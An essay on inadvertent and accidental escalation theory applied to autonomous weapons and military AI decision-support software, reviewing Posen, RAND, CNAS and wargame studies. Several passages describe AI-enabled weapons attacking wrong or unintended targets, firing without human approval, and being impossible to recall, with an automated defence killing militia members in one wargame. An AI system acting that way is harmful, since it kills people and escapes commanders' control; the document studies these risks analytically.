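# Inadvertent escalation: how autonomous and AI-enabled weapons could cause a war no one intended

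## What inadvertent escalation means and where the idea came from

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side in a conflict deliberately does something it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory, and the conflict grows as a result. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a conventional war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear even though neither government wanted it to. Since about 2016, analysts have applied it to weapons that select targets without an operator and to software that advises commanders. Some fear a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems start or widen a fight faster than people can intervene.

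Suppose two countries are fighting over an island, and one destroys a radar station on the other's mainland. If the attacker's leaders chose the radar to show that they were ready to widen the war, the escalation is deliberate. If they wanted only to protect their aircraft, and did not know that the radar also gave warning of nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent. If they aimed at a ship and the missile went astray, the escalation is accidental. The damage looks the same in all three cases, so the government that lost the radar has to guess which one occurred.

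### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The distinction in this form comes from Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They wrote *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) for the US Air Force after a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. They define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds are subjective, a state can cross one without realising it.

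A combatant escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses such a line to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. It escalates inadvertently when it intends the act but not the escalation, because it misjudges how the opponent will view the act or fails to foresee consequences two or three steps later. It escalates accidentally when its leaders did not intend even the act, as when a bomber crew gets lost, a machine fails, or a unit misunderstands or ignores its orders.

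RAND's main historical case of inadvertent escalation is China's entry into the Korean War. After expelling the North Korean army from the South, United Nations forces advanced into the North in late 1950. Officials had considered the possibility of Chinese intervention and dismissed it. China sent its army in, and the war lasted two more years. Historians long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Thomas Christensen's later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the Koreas, far to the south. Beijing had tried to communicate its intention to fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message.

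In the crisis of July 1914, the German government did not understand its own plans. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted above all to keep Britain out of the war, but he ordered a mobilisation that required troops to cross the Belgian border and seize Liège, which would activate Britain's treaty commitment to Belgium. Only the German army could have told him this. RAND's example of accidental escalation is the night of 24 August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

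The remedies differ too. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter a leader who does not realize that an action would escalate the conflict. That leader needs to learn where the opponent's thresholds lie. Commanders rely on training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement to prevent accidents. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and gestures of reassurance may encourage an opponent to push harder.

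Writing on AI often merges inadvertent and accidental escalation. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, defines them separately and then treats them as a single risk that autonomous weapons increase. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, groups both under "unintentional" escalation, along with catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two rivals against each other. "Unintended escalation" is a usable term for inadvertent and accidental escalation together, but it hides a practical difference. If a drone hits the wrong vehicle because of a software fault, better testing might have prevented it. But no test of the drone would have revealed the danger if it destroyed exactly the target its commander wanted and the commander did not know what that target meant to the enemy.

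Some cases fall between categories. A government that receives a false report may deliberately retaliate for an attack that never happened. RAND likens this to accidental escalation, and it is the relevant case for software that gives warnings or advice.

### Posen's argument

Posen set out the theory in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and then in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). It holds that a conventional campaign can wear down an enemy's nuclear deterrent without anyone having ordered an attack on it. Armed forces in a conventional war routinely attack radars, airfields, communication centres and submarines because that helps them win, but some of those targets also carry the enemy's nuclear weapons, give warning of an attack on them, or connect them to the leadership.

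The side under attack can see the damage but can't be sure of its purpose. A radar destroyed to let aircraft through looks the same as one destroyed to hide incoming missiles. If the damage continues, the leadership may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate at all. It then has reasons to put its remaining forces on alert, disperse them or, in the extreme case, use them while it still can. The attacker, knowing that its own aims are limited, may mistake these steps for unprovoked aggression and respond in kind. Posen sees this sort of escalation as a natural accompaniment of conventional fighting, rather than a mindless accident or a choice in favour of nuclear war.

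Posen traced the danger to three causes. One is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis made famous. Measures a state takes to make itself safer can make others less safe, and they respond. The dilemma is most severe where attacking is easier than defending, and where nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Scholars usually use the idea to explain peacetime arms races, but Posen applied it to wars already under way, when each side has much better reasons to assume the worst.

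Offensive military doctrine worsens the dilemma because plans for deep, early strikes target radars and command posts from the first days, long before anyone can learn how the enemy interprets their loss. This emphasis continued after the Cold War. RAND found in 2008 that American and Chinese operational doctrine both stressed surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither appeared to consider how an adversary might react in a limited war.

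The last cause is the fog of war, the 19th-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that commanders act on incomplete and unreliable information. Civilian leaders may not know what their own forces are hitting, which makes a campaign harder for them to control. Each side also has more trouble telling what the enemy intends and more readily suspects a surprise attack.

Posen's best-known case is a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on NATO's northern flank. According to RAND's summary, NATO operations there would have included suppressing Soviet air-defence radars and attacking Soviet ballistic missile submarines in the Arctic Ocean. Suppressing the radars would have protected NATO aircraft, an ordinary aim in any air campaign. But Moscow relied partly on those radars to detect an attack, and the submarines were the part of its arsenal most likely to survive one. Losing both at once would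 have left Soviet leaders with a crippled warning system and a shrinking ability to retaliate, while American nuclear forces remained intact.

An American nuclear first strike might well have begun in the same way. Soviet leaders could have concluded that they would soon be helpless and should use nuclear weapons before then. This could have happened without anyone making a mistake. Every NATO unit could have obeyed its orders, the Soviet reports of losses could have been accurate, and the fear would have been a reasonable response to them. Moscow would not have known NATO's intentions, and NATO would have had trouble proving them in the middle of a war. Soviet leaders could not easily have warned NATO off beforehand either, because, as RAND observes, it would have been unthinkable for them to announce the weakness, even though an American political scientist could publish it in a journal.

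### The argument from restraint

Critics answer that leaders who face nuclear war have the strongest possible reasons to hold back. A Soviet leader who feared a first strike would also have known that firing first would cause the destruction he feared. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* adds from history that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation.

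In 1982, Posen argued that the leaders of both superpowers had to recognise the escalatory pressures of a major conventional war and guard against them. Otherwise, those pressures could push them towards decisions they neither intended nor wished to make. Their wish to survive would restrain them only from dangers they had noticed. Escalation can be inadvertent even when a leader authorises it, because the other side may have provoked that decision without meaning to. Beijing authorised its intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Soviet leader in Posen's scenario authorises the launch, but both were responding to what the other side had done earlier.

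History gives the sceptics a good case that such escalation is unlikely. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought, so Posen's northern flank scenario remains a prediction. A recent event resembles part of it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts how Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Nuclear-capable bombers were based there, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That is some evidence for restraint but a weak test of Posen's argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear arsenal and Moscow had no reason to mistake the raid for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Posen's successors worry about a direct clash between Russia and NATO. In *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), analysts at the Dutch institute Clingendael judged the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation between the two serious and underrated,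 partly because Russia's command systems were deteriorating and its conventional and nuclear systems were intermingled.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the human role

Applying Posen's argument to AI requires some terms that governments have not fully settled. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is essentially the definition used by the US Department of Defense, whose rules for such weapons are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Autonomy in this sense does not require modern AI. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and radars are the sort of target Posen worried about.

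Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, which is roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack unprompted, but a person supervises and can stop it. The Pentagon counts these weapons as autonomous. With a human out of the loop, no one is involved in the attack after the weapon is activated.

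How much a weapon does without human approval depends on its orders as much as its engineering. The American company Anduril says its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under one supervisor. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A military could drop that rule without modifying the drone, and an enemy observing the drone could not tell whether the rule was in force.

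Contrary to a common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The same month, a Senate committee approved draft legislation that would specify what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

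A decision-support system is software that informs or advises decision-makers without itself using force. It may combine sensor reports, propose targets or rank possible courses of action. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so much of this software falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and times strikes should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. For inadvertent escalation, the software's legal category matters less than its role in the decision. The danger Posen described arises when one government interprets another's actions, and a program that summarises the evidence for a president may matter more at that moment than any drone.

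### Johnson's adaptation, and what needs no AI

Johnson, a scholar of international relations at Aberdeen, took Posen's three causes and asked how AI would affect each. On the security dilemma, he argues that AI-enabled conventional weapons may look to a rival like a threat to its nuclear forces, even when their owner built them for defence. A faster war would leave the rival less time to find out what the weapons were for. He adds that armed forces which depend on digital networks become more vulnerable as well as more powerful, and that this gives both sides a reason to strike first.

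His discussion of doctrine is mostly about targeting. AI could help a military track missile submarines and mobile launchers, which survive because they are hard to find. He thinks it matters less whether this works than whether the adversary believes it does. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. If so, AI can raise the risk of escalation before anyone has fielded it, because an adversary that overestimates it may already fear a disarming strike.

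His discussion of the fog of war is less convincing as an argument about AI. He expects disinformation and the volume of information to overload leaders in a crisis, but he grants that this does not fundamentally change the premise that they act under uncertainty. His examples, neither of which depended on AI, are a mistaken missile alert sent to phones in Hawaii in 2018 and the false and doctored images that inflamed the confrontation between India and Pakistan in 2019.

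The core of Posen's mechanism requires only an attack on a target with two uses and an enemy who expects the worst, so it can operate without AI. Panda and Acton apply it to today's forces in *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* without mentioning AI. In a war with Russia, the United States might attack the radars that track its satellites, and Moscow, which uses such radars to detect attacks on its nuclear forces, might conclude that a disarming campaign had begun. In Korea, strikes meant to cut the leadership off from its troops could look to Kim Jong Un like an attempt to overthrow him. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could degrade its nuclear command as well.

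AI therefore has a narrower part in the theory. It speeds up war, adds information of doubtful quality, and makes hidden forces easier to find, or at least makes them seem so. Johnson supports these claims with reasoning and examples rather than measurement, though a RAND wargame published in 2020 had already tried to observe some of the effects of autonomy directly. Better tracking would change Posen's argument most. A government under conventional attack can wait as long as it trusts that its submarines and mobile launchers will survive, and much of the case for restraint depends on that trust.

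## The theoretical case that autonomous weapons raise the risk

Autonomous weapons could start the kind of spiral Posen described, but without a commander choosing the target, as one does in his scenario without knowing what it means to the enemy. Much of this argument comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) set aside the legal and moral questions, assumed that such weapons would work properly most of the time, and asked how much damage one that failed could do before a person stopped it.

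### One fault in many weapons

Scharre compares several weapons that attack radars and supposes that all of them carry the same flawed sensor, which mistakes friendly or civilian equipment for an enemy radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. If it hits the wrong thing, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one because it attacks by crashing into it. Its operators may be unable to call it back. A reusable drone carrying several missiles, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

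The danger grows when a military owns hundreds of copies of the same autonomous weapon. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but copies of the same software will fail in the same way under the same conditions. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed that crossing it would cause the failure.

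More testing reduces software errors but does not eliminate them. Scharre cites estimates that commercial software contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and that rigorous checking can bring this down to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave some 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

He also draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow studied systems that are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed,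 and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but, over a long enough period, inevitable. Weapons also face an enemy who looks for faults and tries to trigger them.

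Escalation that began this way would be accidental, since nobody ordered the attack. Perrow's theory gives good reason to expect that some autonomous weapons will fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often, and Scharre himself notes that accidents in aviation and nuclear power are rare. A failure can escalate a conflict only if it happens within reach of an adversary and destroys something the adversary cares about, so a drone that attacked its own side would be a disaster but not an escalation. A fault shared by a whole fleet would be especially hard to explain as an accident, because simultaneous attacks in several places look planned.

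### A valid target at the wrong moment

A weapon can also do exactly what its programmers intended and still start a fight its commander did not want. Launching a Harpy, which does not return, is already a decision to use force. But a military can send a recoverable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any shooting. If the drone is allowed to attack anything that matches its target list, Scharre argues, the military may have handed it the decision to begin hostilities.

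CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Scharre wrote with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, develops the point. Rival forces meet constantly in places such as the South China Sea and the border between India and Pakistan. Their orders often amount to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human officer can interpret such orders and disregard an instruction that no longer fits the situation, but a drone with a fixed rule will apply it regardless. A commander who deploys such drones in a crisis therefore commits in advance to certain actions, without being able to foresee every situation in which the drones will take them.

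Scharre gives an example of a person changing an attack at the last moment. During the air war over Kosovo in April 1999, an American crew was steering a missile towards coordinates that headquarters had supplied for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what appeared to be a church steeple, so the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

Current language models can interpret broad guidance, such as an instruction to hold ground without starting a war, so CNAS's 2021 claim that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand such guidance is out of date. The objection still applies to weapons that run on fixed rules. If a weapon carried a more capable model, the worry would be whether it interpreted an ambiguous order the same way as the commander, which is harder to test than whether it can tell a radar from a church.

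This is also accidental escalation, because no one wanted the attack, and it resembles a unit exceeding its orders. But engineers looking for a malfunction afterwards would find none.

### The flash crash and the price of a book about flies

Two opposing autonomous systems may interact badly even if each behaves sensibly on its own. Rivals do not share their software, so neither can test its weapons against the other's before they meet. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that experience will solve this problem, because both sides will keep replacing their systems and what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next. They also can't make their weapons fully predictable, because a more adaptable enemy would exploit that.

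The term "flash war" is modelled on the stock market's "flash crash". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre pointed to the sudden crashes that computerised trading had produced and warned that battlefields lack the safeguards regulators have installed in markets. In the best-known crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the two US market regulators' official account. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unsteady, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program with a target of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so the program sold faster as the market became busier. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell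 within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, and these trades also counted as volume. At the worst point, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

By 2:45:28, outstanding offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back where it had started. Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

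The 2010 flash crash is an imperfect example of machines fighting machines. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an official who worked on the investigation, rejected the idea that these firms had directly caused the wave of selling, though he said they "did ride that wave down". Many firms told the investigators that they had stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real, and their withdrawal made the fall worse. This part of the crash does not carry over to war, because armed forces that pulled back in similar confusion would probably calm the situation.

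A smaller case shows the interaction more clearly. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a member of his biology lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on sale for over a million dollars each. Eisen watched the prices for a week. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the new figure. Eisen guesses that the rival seller did not have the book and wanted a margin to cover buying the other copy if an order came in.

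Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price was 27% higher after one round and nearly eleven times its starting level after ten. A book that started at $100 would reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 52 rounds. Prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two factors is greater than one, so neither seller could have predicted the rise by examining only its own program. The undercutting program, run against a fixed price, would have lowered its price slightly and stopped.

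If one country's defences answer every attack with slightly less force than they received, and another's answer with a quarter more, the fighting will grow even though the first country built a restrained system. Unlike the book's price, however, it could not grow for ever, because weapons run out. The booksellers' programs also took a day over each round, so people had time to intervene but weren't looking. When someone did notice, one seller cut its price to $106.23 and the other's program followed it down to $134.97. Two automated forces might wind down in the same way, provided one government was willing to hold fire first and trust the other's software to follow.

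The biggest difference between markets and war is that markets have a referee. An exchange can halt both parties to a trade at the same instant, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled the worst-priced trades. Regulators later added a pause for any major share that moved 10% or more within five minutes. No one can undo a missile strike, and Scharre notes that war has no arbiter to call "time out". He concludes that armed forces will have to build their own fail-safes. The crash suggests that this may be difficult if each force acts separately. Many trading firms already had automatic pauses in 2010, but Berman found that these triggered at different times and in different ways, which added to the disorder.

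An exchange of fire between autonomous weapons would be accidental escalation if neither government had ordered the first shot, though both would have approved the rules that led to it.

### The pressure to delegate

Commanders who know all this might still take people out of the loop because they expect an opponent to do so. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun on American warships that shoots down incoming missiles. Waiting for a sailor to approve each shot could mean losing the ship, so the crew can set the gun to fire by itself. If the rest of a battle became as fast, human approval would be a handicap everywhere. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which people can no longer keep pace a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS fears this could happen even if neither side wants it, because each may delegate decisions to weapons, and to software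 that advises commanders, only to keep up with the other.

The same fear can shorten testing. A government that believes its rival is about to field a new system has a reason to field its own before the engineers are satisfied, which gives the rival more reason to hurry. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. It suggests that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended. In 2021, however, CNAS described military spending on AI as modest and talk of an arms race as overblown. Armed forces also have a reason to resist shorter testing, because they want equipment that works.

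Pressure of this kind makes accidents more likely, but it can also produce inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. A government may deliberately switch its air defences to automatic during a crisis as a precaution, and its opponent may take this for preparation to attack. The danger is worse with nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how a state that feared losing a fast conventional war might adopt a policy of launching its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, or authorise local commanders in advance to use them. Either step would look threatening to the other side and leave less time to discover a mistake. Escalation of this kind comes closest to Posen's security dilemma, and it can happen without any weapon malfunctioning.

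### Objections

Even if decisions are made faster, ships still need days to cross an ocean. Horowitz makes a similar point about using AI to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. The attacker would have to track many launchers at once and pass their positions to its own forces, and the launchers would have moved by the time its weapons arrived. These delays are a strong argument against the idea that two countries could slide into full-scale war in seconds. The argument is weaker where forces are already close together, as with patrolling aircraft or a ship under missile attack, because the shooting could be over before a minister could intervene. The minister would still have time to decide what to do next, but would have to answer for sunken ships and perhaps dead sailors.

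Leaders still make that decision, and Horowitz thinks pessimists underrate how much leaders dislike limiting their own options. He finds it hard to see why a military that tests its systems strictly and insists on control of its most destructive weapons would automate the steps towards nuclear war. Leys adds that autonomy might give leaders a way to avoid war. He imagines a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shooting down a Turkish jet, and Moscow blaming the battery's targeting software. Washington could accept the explanation, true or not, as grounds for avoiding a fight with Russia: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He also expects the loss of a drone to anger the public less than the loss of a pilot. There was an outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016, but the reaction was muted when China seized an American underwater drone that December.

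Leys qualifies both points. A victim may hold the weapon's owner responsible whatever caused the attack. Governments that risk only machines may also send more patrols into disputed areas, making crises more frequent even if each is less dangerous. And leaders can only choose restraint if they can control their weapons. In another of his scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships and then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, one of the submarines sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call the others off, and China abandons the talks. Leys invented these scenarios to explore the logic, so they can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen.

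Some strategists might welcome weapons that no one can call off, because they make a threat believable. American troops in South Korea deter an invasion partly because their deaths would oblige Washington to fight. Losing robots would not create the same obligation. Leys considers a substitute in which machines are programmed to strike the North if enough of its soldiers cross the border, and then to cut their own communications so that no president could back down. A computer glitch or a large military exercise might set them off. The more basic problem, which Leys takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is that a threat works only if the other side believes it will be spared for complying, and a government that cannot stop its weapons cannot promise that.

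AI could also make war less likely by giving governments better information. CNAS says it might reveal an opponent's real strength and so prevent a war based on a misjudgment. Horowitz suggests that software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But CNAS also says AI could make misjudgments more likely, because military strength that depends on software is harder for outsiders to assess than the number of tanks. Training early-warning software is also a problem, because there have been no large nuclear attacks and developers would have to use simulated ones.

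Horowitz expects the balance between these effects to change with time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much and overlook its errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a warning system that has become reliable. Their expectations come to match what it can do only with experience. He thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

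Horowitz's most far-reaching objection is that AI may not be the main danger. A state that is sure enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to let it retaliate gains little from handing early warning or launch decisions to software it does not fully trust, but a state that fears a disarming strike may accept the risk. On this view, a dangerous use of AI is largely a symptom of existing insecurity. Horowitz suggests that this could explain why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems while American officials have been unenthusiastic about them, and why North Korea or Pakistan might find automation tempting.

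Johnson's point about tracking suggests that AI may itself make nuclear forces less secure. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because tracking submarines across an ocean would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and ways of communicating under water. He grants that his doubts depend on how quickly those technologies improve. Secure nuclear forces would not prevent two drones from firing on each other over a disputed island, but they would give both governments less reason to panic afterwards.

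Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. But his account implies that the states least confident in their ability to retaliate should be the first to automate, a prediction that others can check.

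## What wargames and simulations have found

In a wargame, people act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Wargames supply some of the evidence that Horowitz found lacking, because researchers can watch players make decisions about weapons that few armed forces own yet. But players don't fear for their lives or their countries, and the results depend on who plays and what the designers set in advance.

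### RAND's game in East Asia

RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the game's moves later that year.

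China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack did little harm because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. Players used such settings to signal resolve, but China only watched the exercise.

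China next tried a limited blockade of Japan, for which its AI sent one destroyer to one port. The move bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship in the process.

When Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. Missile defences stopped only part of the attack, and the fleets withdrew out of range with damage and casualties. China declared victory. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking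 China's carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the game, but its summary does not identify which move caused it. The missile defences were probably the fastest systems, but they provoked nothing during the exercise, and later they were responding to missiles already in the air. The blockade was slow enough for the Americans to puzzle over it. The most likely causes are the sinking of the cargo ship and the shooting down of the aircraft, because China had left many battlefield decisions to AI. But Sasakawa's explanation for even these attacks is that each side misread the other and that attacking a craft with nobody aboard seemed a small step. The reported moves support that explanation better than they support the argument about speed.

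The sinking of the cargo ship also fits the strict definition of inadvertent escalation, if the Chinese side expected an attack without casualties to be treated as a minor incident. The later steps were deliberate, because the allies knew they were killing a crew and China knew it was attacking two fleets.

In RAND's analysis of the game, escalation is least likely where people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because someone can stop an attack and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. This was roughly the position of Japan and the United States. Escalation is most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. The allies' arrangement was safer, but it left them reacting to events while China chose when to escalate. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed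 ones, which matches the old reasoning about American troops in South Korea.

Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads players to new insights. The one-ship blockade is a good example, since few analysts would have listed among the dangers that an enemy's software might do something pointless and that people would waste time interpreting it. But a single game can't show that AI caused the outcome. No second group played the same crisis with crewed ships and human staffs, and such a group might also have ended up exchanging missiles. Different players with the same machines might have stopped after the blockade.

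### When the lost aircraft has no crew

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had already run a game with a comparison group, which he described in *Game of Drones* (2019). In the autumn of 2017, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard. Each team played the same planning cell in an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional autocracy, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a US ally, and most of the wreckage had fallen on Katunia's side of the border. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone and three that it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

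None of the four drone teams used force or tried to recover the wreckage. They recommended diplomatic protests, armed escorts for later flights or a higher alert level, and they made jokes. One participant asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" The other three teams all planned airstrikes on Katunian forces, and most also sent troops across the line to recover the bodies. They were angry, and they also wanted to weaken Katunia's air defences before any further fighting.

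Lin-Greenberg considered seven teams too few for statistical analysis, but a simple calculation gives some idea of how easily luck could have produced the result. If three of the seven teams were going to order airstrikes whatever kind of aircraft they had lost, chance would have put exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. The difference is therefore probably real, but seven teams are too few to estimate how large it would be among actual governments.

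*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) supports the wargame findings with a survey experiment. Real events also fit the findings. Russia retaliated in 2015 after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian plane, but not after Turkey shot down a Russian drone (The World, *Ladder theory*, 2022).

Lin-Greenberg's finding is compatible with RAND's game, in which the loss of uncrewed craft led to a missile battle, because the two concern different decisions. Lin-Greenberg studied a government that had just lost a drone, while the escalation in RAND's game began with a government deciding whether to attack an uncrewed craft. Lin-Greenberg argues, much as Leys does, that drones make states use force more often but help limit escalation once a crisis has begun. If, for example, losing a drone were a third as likely to bring retaliation as losing a crewed plane, but governments shot down five times as many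 drones, retaliation would be about two thirds more common. CNAS and the Hoover Institution held an exercise on rules for uncrewed craft because of the prospect of more frequent encounters (Breaking Defense, 2024).

The allies in RAND's game eventually killed people over the loss of uncrewed aircraft, which no drone team in Lin-Greenberg's experiment came close to doing. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to a single incident, and then their game ended. RAND's players had already been through a blockade and the loss of a ship, and the submarine they could hit had a crew. Players who show restraint after one loss may not keep showing it after a fourth or fifth.

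The experiment also provides little evidence about autonomy, because a Predator has a pilot on the ground and nothing in the scenario happened too fast for people to follow. Most of the theory concerns machines that attack, but the experiment tested what happens when a machine is attacked.

### An automated weapon that kills by mistake

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came closer to that theory with a game in which an automated defence system fires on the wrong people. They had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams, each acting as senior American officials who advise the president. The game is set in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where boats of China's maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group. The navy has a new AI system that links all the group's defences and can either fire by itself or wait for a person to approve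 each shot. According to the briefing, the system is 25 to 30% more effective when it fires by itself.

In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using the system. Some learned that it had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85% of the time in testing, others 95 to 99%. The researchers also varied how well the crew had trained on it. In the second move, the president had switched the system on, whatever the team had advised, and a destroyer had killed a significant number of Chinese militia members. All teams learned that the weapon had not performed as intended. In some versions, China then called for calm and pulled its boats back, while in others it claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan.

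China's behaviour after the killings had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The result for accuracy is worrying, because an error rate of up to 30% ought to matter to anyone deciding whether a weapon may fire without approval. However, only about 24 of the 48 teams were given each accuracy figure, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

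The teams' earlier choices also mattered. A team that had chosen aggressive options before the misfire had a 94% probability of choosing them afterwards, compared with 65% for a team that had chosen restraint. The teams were less warlike than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted gathering intelligence as aggressive, along with military action to preserve the status quo. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

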